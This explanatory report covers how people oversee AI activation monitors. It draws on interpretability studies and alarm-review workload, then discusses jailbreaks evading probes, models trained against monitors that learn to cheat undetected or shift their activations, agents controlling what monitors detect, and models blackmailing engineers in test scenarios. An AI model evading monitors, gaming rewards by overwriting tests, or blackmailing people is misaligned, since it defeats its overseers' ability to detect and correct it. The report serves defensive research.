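Seeing exactly how a model works doesn't necessarily help people notice its mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a simple model.

The model predicted an apartment's price by multiplying its features by fixed weights and adding the results. Some participants saw the weights and others saw only the predicted price. The researchers also varied whether the model used two features or eight. They chose apartments for which all versions predicted the same rounded price, with one exception, so nearly every difference in behaviour had to come from the presentation.

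In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised estimating the prices of ten apartments, learning the real price after each one, and then estimated twelve more. People who saw a two-feature model's weights were better at guessing what it would predict, but they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature model without weights. All the groups that had a model would have been more accurate on ordinary apartments if they had copied its predictions.

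The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, $1.05 million in total, and didn't account for the odd combination, so its prediction was far too high. People who could see the model's weights stayed closer to this prediction than people who couldn't, even though the weights showed where the error came from. A repeat with 750 people and lower prices gave the same result.

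The same participants therefore relied too little on the model when it was right and too much when it was badly wrong. Telling operators to trust a monitor more, or less, can't correct both errors.

The researchers suspected that the numbers distracted people from the apartment itself. To test this, they gave 800 people the two-feature model and showed half of them a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among people who got no warning, those who saw the weights did worse again. The warning improved everyone's estimates and left no clear difference between those who saw the weights and those who didn't.

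This supports the idea of information overload, but the warning was unrealistically accurate. It appeared only on the two apartments where the model was badly wrong. An automatic detector of unusual cases would also flag some ordinary ones, and people might learn to ignore its warnings.

### Experts who trusted the charts

The apartment experiments used members of the public, but experts can also miss problems. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 data scientists a tool that charted how a model used features such as age and education to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers had built six common problems into the exercise, and participants noticed an average of 2.5.

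One problem was that the researchers had changed the ages of 10% of the high earners to 38, so the charts showed a sudden jump in predicted income at that age. One participant noticed the jump and couldn't explain it, but concluded that it "makes sense" because the chart clearly showed it. On average, participants rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Some trusted the tools partly because they were popular and publicly available.

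The researchers then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. About half saw charts with scrambled labels, which presented the least important features as the most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but few people in either group voiced suspicions about the data, the model or the tools. The scrambled charts also made no clear difference to how ready people thought the model was for use, and about two-thirds of all participants rated it as ready.

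People read charts from one tool more accurately and with less mental effort than charts from the other. They were also more sceptical of the model when that tool's charts were scrambled. An unclear display can therefore make a faulty readout harder to recognise.

### When the readout is called an intention

A display could present the same activation as "Risk score: 0.80" or as "The agent intends to delete both copies", but operators may find the sentence more persuasive. A number between 0 and 1 leaves them room to ask how often such scores are right. The sentence reads like a colleague's report of someone's decision and omits the chance that the decoder is wrong. It also makes the plan sound settled, although a network may drop a decoded plan before acting on it.

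The survey by Kaur and colleagues gives some indirect support. Some participants used the features in a chart to build a story about why a person earned a high income, even when the labels were scrambled. A text decoder gives operators a finished story, parts of which may be made up.

But a label alone may have little effect. In their third apartment experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues told some participants that the predictions came from a "human expert" instead of a model. Participants followed both about equally closely. The researchers suggest this was because participants saw many predictions and could judge the source for themselves. An administrator who blocks a deletion may never learn whether the agent would have carried it out, so experience may do less to correct a misleading label.

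None of these experiments compared the label "intention" with a plain risk score. The hospital could do so itself by showing two groups of administrators the same cases with different wording. Until it has the results, a safer label would describe the forecast and its record: "Forecast: may delete both copies. In test runs, 6 of 10 readings like this came before a double deletion." Even this label could mislead if harm was much more common in the test runs than in ordinary work.

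### From simulated convoys to decoded activations

These experiments didn't test decoded activations either, and they all predate today's language-model agents. Participants saw accurate information, whereas a decoder's output may be inaccurate. They were shown the apartment model's actual weights, and researchers had written the reasons RoboLeader gave. Someone reading a decoded intention has to judge both whether the agent is making a mistake and whether the decoder has described the agent correctly.

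The experiments also gave people frequent practice with errors. A third of RoboLeader's suggestions were wrong, so participants had good reason to stay alert. At the hospital, nearly every alarm is false and nearly every task that raises no alarm is harmless, so an administrator could go months without seeing a case where careful checking makes a difference.

Finally, RoboLeader's simulation paused while participants decided, and no real patient records or vehicles were at stake. The results are therefore weak evidence about decisions under real time pressure. They are better evidence that extra information can backfire than of how often it will with a live readout.

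### Designing a more useful display

The evidence for showing uncertainty is mixed. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016) found that showing it on a vehicle-management display improved performance, although people found the display less usable. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) reports that showing uncertainty didn't raise trust any further. An earlier study cited in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* found that information about sensor accuracy and uncertainty helped people classify targets correctly, but they took longer and reported a heavier workload.

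Operator performance is a better test of a display than trust, because trust should fall when a readout is unreliable. The convoy results also suggest that a display should show the operator what to do about the uncertainty. For example, "This forecast is four minutes old, so take a new reading before you decide" is more useful to an administrator than "Information is four hours old," which leaves them to guess how to respond.

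Some researchers recommend showing a system's past performance in a simple form. This makes sense for decoders, whose accuracy varies between tasks, but it may not help much. In the apartment experiments, participants had compared ten of the model's predictions with real prices and still misjudged when to rely on it. The record should at least come from similar cases, because a decoder that was right in 95% of small clean-ups may do much worse on bulk deletions.

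The administrator could also make a judgement before the readout appears. In the third apartment experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before learning that a model would help them. They then saw its predictions and could revise their estimates. People who saw the model's weights were no worse at correcting its mistakes than people who didn't. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the initial estimate made people look at each apartment more closely. But other parts of the procedure also changed, so the experiment doesn't prove that the initial estimate made the difference.

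An initial judgement also makes over-trust measurable. The researchers used a quantity called *weight of advice*:

|final judgement − first judgement| / |advice − first judgement|

Suppose the administrator first puts the chance that a command is harmful at 20%, then sees a readout of 80% and settles on 65%. The weight given to the readout is (65 − 20) / (80 − 20) = 0.75, which means the administrator moved three-quarters of the way towards it. If the weight is just as high for readouts that turn out to be wrong, the administrator isn't telling accurate readouts from inaccurate ones.

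A live monitor makes it harder to keep the administrator's first judgement independent. If software holds only suspicious commands, the administrator knows that a held command was flagged before seeing any readout. The hospital could hide this by also holding some commands that the monitor didn't flag. That would take more review time, but somebody would then check some of the unflagged commands.

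The known test cases that the previous section used to check the decoder can also show whether the administrator is still paying attention. Airport security software does something similar by adding images of weapons to X-ray scans of real bags. The hospital could insert two harmful commands a day into the review queue, with their connection to the database disabled. Over 20 working days, an administrator who catches 90% of them would miss about 4 of the 40, and one who approves half of them unread would miss about 20.

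Ordinary accuracy figures wouldn't show whether an administrator reads flagged commands before approving them. If 200 false alarms and one real one arrive each day, an administrator who approves every flagged command unread is right 99.5% of the time. Some test cases should reach the administrator without an alarm, to check whether anyone catches what the monitor misses. Test cases also have to look like real work, because people may otherwise learn to recognise them and relax on everything else.

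Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also suggest hiding a model's workings until someone asks for them, though they didn't test this. The administrator could start with the command, the number of affected patients and a short forecast, then open the decoder's full output if something looked odd.

### How many alarms one person can review

A careful display helps only if someone has time to read it. The number of reviewers a monitor needs is

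alarms per day × minutes per case / minutes each reviewer has per day

At a false-alarm rate of 2%, the hospital gets about 200 alarms a day. If each takes 6 minutes to check, checking them all takes 20 hours. The hospital therefore needs four administrators if each can spend 6 hours a day on reviews.

If the hospital has only one administrator, the queue grows by 140 commands a day and reaches 700 after five days. The administrator could clear it by spending less than two minutes on each command or by approving most of them unread. Either would happen because the hospital set a threshold without counting its staff, though it would look like a failure of attention.

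To compare the alternatives, suppose that harmless and harmful scores follow the same two normal distributions as in the previous section, before any drift, and that the administrator judges every case they read correctly:

| Policy | Cases reviewed per day | Review time | Harmful commands stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review every alarm | 200 | 20 hours | 83% |
| Review 60 alarms at random and approve the rest | 60 | 6 hours | 25% |
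| Raise the threshold until there are 60 alarms | 60 | 6 hours | 69% |
| Run an automated check first | 20 | 2 hours | 79% |

The last row assumes that the automated check removes 90% of the false alarms and wrongly dismisses 5% of the true ones. With one administrator, raising the threshold stops far more harmful commands than letting alarms pile up, even though the monitor then detects fewer. If the administrator correctly judges only 80% of the harmful commands they read, every figure in the last column falls by a fifth.

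Daily totals can also obscure bursts of alarms. If one bulk clean-up sets off 40 alarms at once, a single administrator needs nearly four hours to reach the last one. That delay is acceptable for a deletion on hold but too long for a moving robot.

A fixed limit of 60 alarms a day could hide an increase in harm, such as when an attacker starts sending the agent harmful instructions. The hospital should limit how many cases each person receives, but record every alarm and call in more reviewers when the total jumps.

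### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

European law treats over-reliance as a problem of design as well as training. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which it is used.

The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, watch for malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to stay aware of *automation bias*, which the Act describes as a tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on a system's output. This requirement applies particularly to systems that give people information or recommendations for a decision. A warning in the manual might make an administrator aware of the risk, but the experiments above give little reason to think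 it would change the administrator's behavior under a heavy workload.

Article 14 also requires that the overseer be able to decide not to use the system, to disregard or reverse its output, and to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. For the hospital's agent, a safe state would mean that no deletion is left half finished. A separate article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An administrator who has to ask a manager before stopping a clean-up may lack that authority.

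The Act doesn't require anyone to decode activations, set a maximum false-alarm rate or say how many cases one person may review. Its duties also apply only to systems it classifies as high-risk. An agent that helps decide which emergency patients to treat first would qualify, but one that only tidies a database might not.

As adopted in 2024, the Act applied Article 14 to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 and to AI in products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the first date to as late as 2 December 2027 and the second to as late as 2 August 2028. Operators can check which dates apply in the consolidated text now in force.

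## What happens when the decoder comes under pressure

A stop button protects the hospital's patients only if an alarm gives somebody a reason to press it. Once the hospital starts holding back commands based on the decoder's readouts, harmful commands that don't set off the alarm are more likely to be carried out than those that do. Pressure to evade the decoder can come from outside users, from training, or from the agent itself.

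| Source | Hospital example | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Outside users | Someone rewords a request for patient records until no alarm goes off | The agent's input |
| Training | Engineers reward the agent for clean-ups that finish without an alarm | The agent's weights |
| The agent | The agent reads in its instructions that software checks its commands | The agent's behaviour and activations during a run |

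The evidence is strongest for pressure from outside users, whom companies already deal with every day. Evidence about pressure from training comes mainly from small models, and evidence about agents that know about the monitor comes mainly from laboratory tests.

### Attacks by users

A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a language model to give harmful help despite its safeguards. Early results suggested that activation monitors would resist jailbreaks well. Patel and Wang (2024), in *Activation Monitoring*, found that simple probes were about as accurate as strong text classifiers and withstood attacks better, however much access the attacker had. The two methods' errors were also uncorrelated, which suggested using both.

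Later results on how well probes withstand attack are more mixed. Kramár and colleagues tested their Gemini probes on two sets of attacks. The first set applied publicly known jailbreaks to requests for help with cyberattacks. For the second, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each request to disguise it, and an automated check confirmed that the new version still drew a harmful answer.

| Monitor | Known jailbreaks missed | Newly written attacks missed | Harmless security conversations flagged |
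|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 70.5% | 47.6% | 8.2% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 3.0% | 14.2% | 75.4% |
| Rolling-window attention probe | 2.4% | 42.5% | 11.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.7% | 20.7% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.6% | 33.9% | 13.1% |

The rolling-window probe missed far fewer known jailbreaks than Flash did, but it missed about twice as many of the new attacks. The moving-average probe did best on the new attacks, but it also flagged three-quarters of the harmless conversations about security. So whether a probe withstands attack better than a text monitor depends on the attack, the probe's design and its threshold. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

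The miss rate for a single attempt also understates what a persistent user can do. In the same study, an automated attacker's first attempt succeeded 26% of the time after the researchers improved its instructions. If ten attempts were independent and equally likely to work, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.74¹⁰, or about 95%. The real figure is probably lower because some requests are much harder to disguise than others. Still, an operator should count suspicious attempts per account as well as judge each request.

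### Anthropic's probe and its second stage

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence in which a probe checks all traffic. Constitutional Classifiers are Anthropic's safeguards against jailbreaks, trained on artificial examples based on written rules about what its models may help with. In this study, the rules concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4% but raised computing costs by 23.7%.

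That version judged the user's prompt and the model's answer separately, so it missed exchanges that looked harmful only when read together. The researchers replaced it with a single classifier that reads the answer in the context of the prompt. This cost more, so they put a smaller classifier in front of it, and later replaced the smaller classifier with a linear probe. The final system has these steps:

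1. The probe reads activations from every layer of Claude as it writes each token, and software smooths the scores with a moving average.
2. If the smoothed score exceeds a threshold, the software sends the exchange to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. This happens to about 5.5% of traffic.
3. The software adds 55% of the probe's score to 45% of the classifier's score and uses the result to decide whether to block the answer.

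Each training label covers a whole exchange, so ordinary training would teach the probe to treat the harmless opening of a harmful answer as suspicious. The robot failure detector similarly learned to count the first seconds of a failed run as failure. The researchers therefore gave most weight to the tokens where the probe was most confident of harm. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens during training.

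Anthropic tested each version by paying people to attack it, which is called *red-teaming*. The attackers tried to get detailed answers to eight dangerous questions. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of the questions at least half as fully as a model without safeguards would.

| System | Computing cost relative to the old system | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Real traffic refused |
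|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade without a probe | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe and second-stage classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system uses about one-fortieth as much computation as the single exchange classifier. Anthropic estimates that it adds roughly 1% to the computation when protecting Claude Opus 4. Its refusal rate was 0.05% over a month of real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, during which it ran in shadow mode. Anthropic compares this with 0.38% for the original classifiers, but the version of the old system in the table refused only 0.073%, and the cascade without a probe refused less than the final system. The probe's clearest benefit is therefore that it reduces computation.

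Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find, and no *universal jailbreak*, meaning a single strategy that gets the system to answer all eight questions with at least half the detail the unprotected model gives. This is encouraging, but the counts are small. At the old system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. At the rate for the cascade without a probe, that chance would be about 48%, so we can't conclude from this test that adding the probe made the system harder to break.

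The red-teamers in Anthropic's paid programme hadn't found a universal jailbreak for the cascade without a probe either, but experts outside the programme did find some, using automated tools and substantial effort. The programme's failure to find one for the final system therefore doesn't show that none exists.

Cunningham and colleagues found good evidence for combining different monitors. On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the probe alone let through almost as few attacks as the Haiku classifier, and the two together let through substantially fewer. The probe's and classifier's scores were less correlated than those of two text classifiers, which fits Patel and Wang's findings. But the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests.

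Anthropic also argues that probes are harder to fool, because an attacker can manipulate a model's answer more easily than its activations. The recorded exchanges are a weak test of this, because the people who wrote the attacks in them probably weren't trying to get past the probe.

### How selection makes silence less informative

A user's attack leaves the agent's network unchanged, but training doesn't. Suppose the hospital's engineers collect 1,000 practice runs to train the next version of the agent. They use the decoder to remove bad examples, and keep only the runs it doesn't flag:

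| | All runs | Flagged and removed | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Good | 900 | 45 | 855 |
| Total | 1,000 | 135 | 865 |

The share of faulty runs falls from 10% to about 1.2% (10 of the 865 kept runs), but the decoder detects none of the 10 that remain. If the next version learned to behave exactly like the kept runs, the same share of its runs would be faulty, and the decoder would flag none of them.

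For the old version, a silent decoder lowered the chance that a run was faulty from 10% to 1.2%. For the new one, the decoder's silence provides no information, because the chance is 1.2% both before and after anyone checks the decoder.

Repeated selection can make undetected faulty runs more common if faulty runs earn more reward, for instance because the shorter deletion command saves time. Suppose each further round of training doubles the odds of an undetected faulty run. The odds start at 10 to 855 and reach 160 to 855 after four rounds. Nearly 16% of runs would then be faulty, more than before the engineers started filtering, and the decoder would flag none of them. A real decoder would probably catch some, because a new version never copies its examples exactly.

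### What happened when researchers trained against monitors

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) tests monitors during training. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on programming problems with a loophole that let it pass by overwriting the tests. A probe or a language-model judge checked each answer, and flagged answers received a lower reward. The researchers ran each experiment ten times, with the training data in a different order each time.

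Most of the monitored runs still ended in cheating. In runs monitored by the probe, the model first moved towards cheating answers that the probe had missed from the start, as in the selection example. The model's activations also shifted in a way that lowered the probe's scores, but only after cheating had become common.

The researchers then tried removing flagged answers instead of penalising them. With the probe, this prevented the shift in activations, but the model still learned to cheat in ways the probe didn't detect. Stronger penalties suppressed more cheating but tended to produce larger shifts. With the heaviest penalties, scaled to the monitor's score, 40% of runs collapsed and produced only wrong answers.

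A monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted how useful it was during training. Simulated monitors that made random mistakes and were 70% or 90% accurate did at least as well as real monitors that were equally or more accurate. Random mistakes give training no pattern to reinforce, whereas a real monitor repeatedly misses the same kinds of cheating.

The monitors worked better after Wong and colleagues lowered their thresholds, added easier problems, and either used a stronger judge or, with probes, removed flagged answers. In a medical chat task where the model had learned to agree with patients' mistaken diagnoses, the improved probe and the improved judge each reduced this behavior to about the rate seen in training without the loophole.

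In another task, the model wrote biographies and earned extra reward for details it had invented. The improved judge stopped this, but the improved probe reduced it by only 9 percentage points. That probe caught 68% of the bad examples in its training data, but only about 30% of those that emerged while the model was learning. No method fully prevented cheating without some loss of performance, and the researchers tested only one small model.

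### The dispute over training on decoder signals

Some researchers want to keep decoders out of training so that they can test the finished agent independently. Nanda (2026), in *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training*, considers this the strongest objection to using decoders there. If training has rewarded the agent for not triggering a lie detector, the absence of a detection is poor evidence that the agent is honest.

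Behavioural tests have had a similar problem. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of recent research, describes attempts to fix models that had blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios. Training on similar scenarios suppressed the blackmail but didn't reduce misalignment in separate audits, so the original test had become less informative.

Nanda nevertheless argues for research on using decoders in training. All training rewards some imperfect measure of what people want, and he sees no fundamental reason to allow this for behaviour but forbid it for activations. Activations might also make some goals easier to specify, such as having the agent behave well for reasons other than knowing that someone is watching. He also doubts that decoders are reliable enough yet to serve as a final test, so keeping them out of training may protect less than it seems to.

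In his view, how robust the decoder must be depends largely on what is easiest for the model to learn. It has to be very robust if the model can earn the reward only by defeating it, but a weaker decoder may be enough if learning the intended behaviour is easier.

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, report a case where the intended behaviour seems to have been easier than fooling the probes. The Goodfire researchers wanted Gemma-3-12B to invent fewer facts. One pair of probes flagged claims as possibly invented, and the model had to defend, withdraw or correct each one. A separate pair scored the withdrawals and corrections and supplied the reward. These reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model, so the model in training could raise its score only by changing what it wrote.

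The complete system reduced invented claims by 58%. Only 10 percentage points of this came from the model initially producing fewer invented claims, and the rest came from its corrections and their influence on later text. The probes cost about one-ninetieth as much as having Gemini check each correction with a web search.

The probes for invented claims determined which claims the model practised on, but their scores were never part of the reward. After training, they still detected 56% to 61% of the invented claims from the trained model's own activations, and 85% to 88% of their flags were correct. Prasad and colleagues caution that longer training might produce a model that evades the reward probes. The use of a frozen copy may partly explain why these results differ from those of Wong and colleagues, whose probes read the changing model's own activations, but the tasks and models also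 differed.

This is the main argument for the compromise of training with one decoder and holding another back for checking. Suppose the hospital's second decoder detects 60% of faulty runs, has a 5% false-alarm rate, and makes its mistakes independently of the first. Among the 865 kept runs, it would flag 6 of the 10 faulty ones and about 43 good ones. The engineers would at least learn that the first decoder had missed something.

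The compromise fails if both decoders have the same blind spots. When Wong and colleagues trained against one language-model judge, its accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three judges they had kept out of training fell by 30% to 34%. The researchers suggest that the judges or their instructions may have been too weak. A commenter on Nanda's post guesses that reinforcement learning against one probe would also affect others, and Nanda replies that researchers should test this.

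Nanda worries more about retraining a probe repeatedly while the agent is learning than about training against a single frozen probe. Engineers could probably fit a new probe after training against a frozen one. With repeated retraining, each new probe would detect the signal again and training would then push against it, which might leave activations that no probe can read easily.

A held-back decoder can also influence which agent is released through the engineers' decisions. If they train ten versions of the agent and release the one that sets off the fewest alarms on this decoder, they have selected for an agent that doesn't trigger it. They would need to limit how often they consult it, or keep a third decoder for the final check.

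*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) describes a way to reward a model for disclosing what influenced its answer. The researchers add something to a prompt that pushes the model towards a particular answer. The model earns the highest reward when it gives that answer and its chain of thought openly names the influence. It is penalised for giving the answer without disclosing the influence, and for claiming to follow the influence without giving the answer. This should make written reasoning more useful to a monitor, but a language model judges the disclosure, so training could also teach the model to exploit that judge's mistakes.

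### When the agent knows about the monitor

An agent can respond to a monitor it knows about without further training. *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that some models can, when instructed, partly control what activation monitors detect, and *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (2026) reports a limited form of this ability in three of ten models. Researchers instructed the models to do this, so the results don't show how often a working agent would use the ability unprompted.

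Knowing about the monitor could also make an agent behave better. If the hospital's agent avoids harmful deletions because it expects the monitor to stop them, patients are safer while the monitor runs. But after months without an alarm, the hospital might wrongly conclude that the agent is trustworthy and switch the monitor off. To find out whether the agent behaves well without the monitor, the hospital would have to test it on a copy of the database where the agent has no sign that anything is checking its commands.

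### Defences and their limits

Two decoders help most when they make different mistakes. If each misses 10% of harmful commands independently and either can raise the alarm, together they miss 1%. If they miss the same commands, they still miss 10%, and the second decoder adds only expense and possibly false alarms. Judging by Anthropic's results, a probe and a text classifier make a better pair than two similar classifiers. But the hospital should check how much their misses overlap on kinds of attacks or faults that were in neither decoder's training data, because decoders trained on the same examples may both miss a new kind.

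Retraining a decoder on the failures people discover is fairly safe when the pressure comes from users, because the agent's activations don't change in response. Anthropic rewards people who report universal jailbreaks and keeps a range of rapid responses ready for new ones. But retraining can't help with failures nobody has found, and one may harm someone before anyone reports it.

The benefit is narrower when the agent is also learning. Wong and colleagues trained a probe on cheating from three earlier training runs. When they repeated those runs with the new probe, the model didn't learn to cheat and its activations didn't shift. In seven runs with the training data in a different order, the probe still suppressed cheating, but the activations shifted about as much as they had with the original probe, which can't be seen from the cheating rate alone.

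Restricting access to a decoder's scores slows anyone trying to find its weak points. The hospital can keep scores out of error messages and any log the agent can read. But users still learn something whenever the software refuses a request, and a simple penalty for flagged answers was enough to shift the model's activations in the experiments by Wong and colleagues. Secrecy also makes outside checks harder, so independent testers need access that ordinary users don't have.

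Anthropic gives some organisations access to models without these classifiers' restrictions, after checking their legitimacy and security. Somebody who steals an organisation's credentials could get the same access, so Anthropic pays contractors to watch forums and black markets for leaked credentials and new jailbreaks.

Regular testing shows whether the other defences still work. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how testers from AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, examined several versions of the classifiers. They found vulnerabilities both before and after deployment, so a single test before release would have missed some of them. Anthropic used the findings to strengthen its safeguards.

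The hospital can run its seeded test cases after every update, but it also needs people to invent new attacks. The rolling-window Gemini probe's miss rate was about 18 times as high on newly written attacks as on known jailbreaks. Even if 100 independent new attacks all fail, the true success rate for attacks of that kind could still be about 3%, and a determined attacker may try a different kind.
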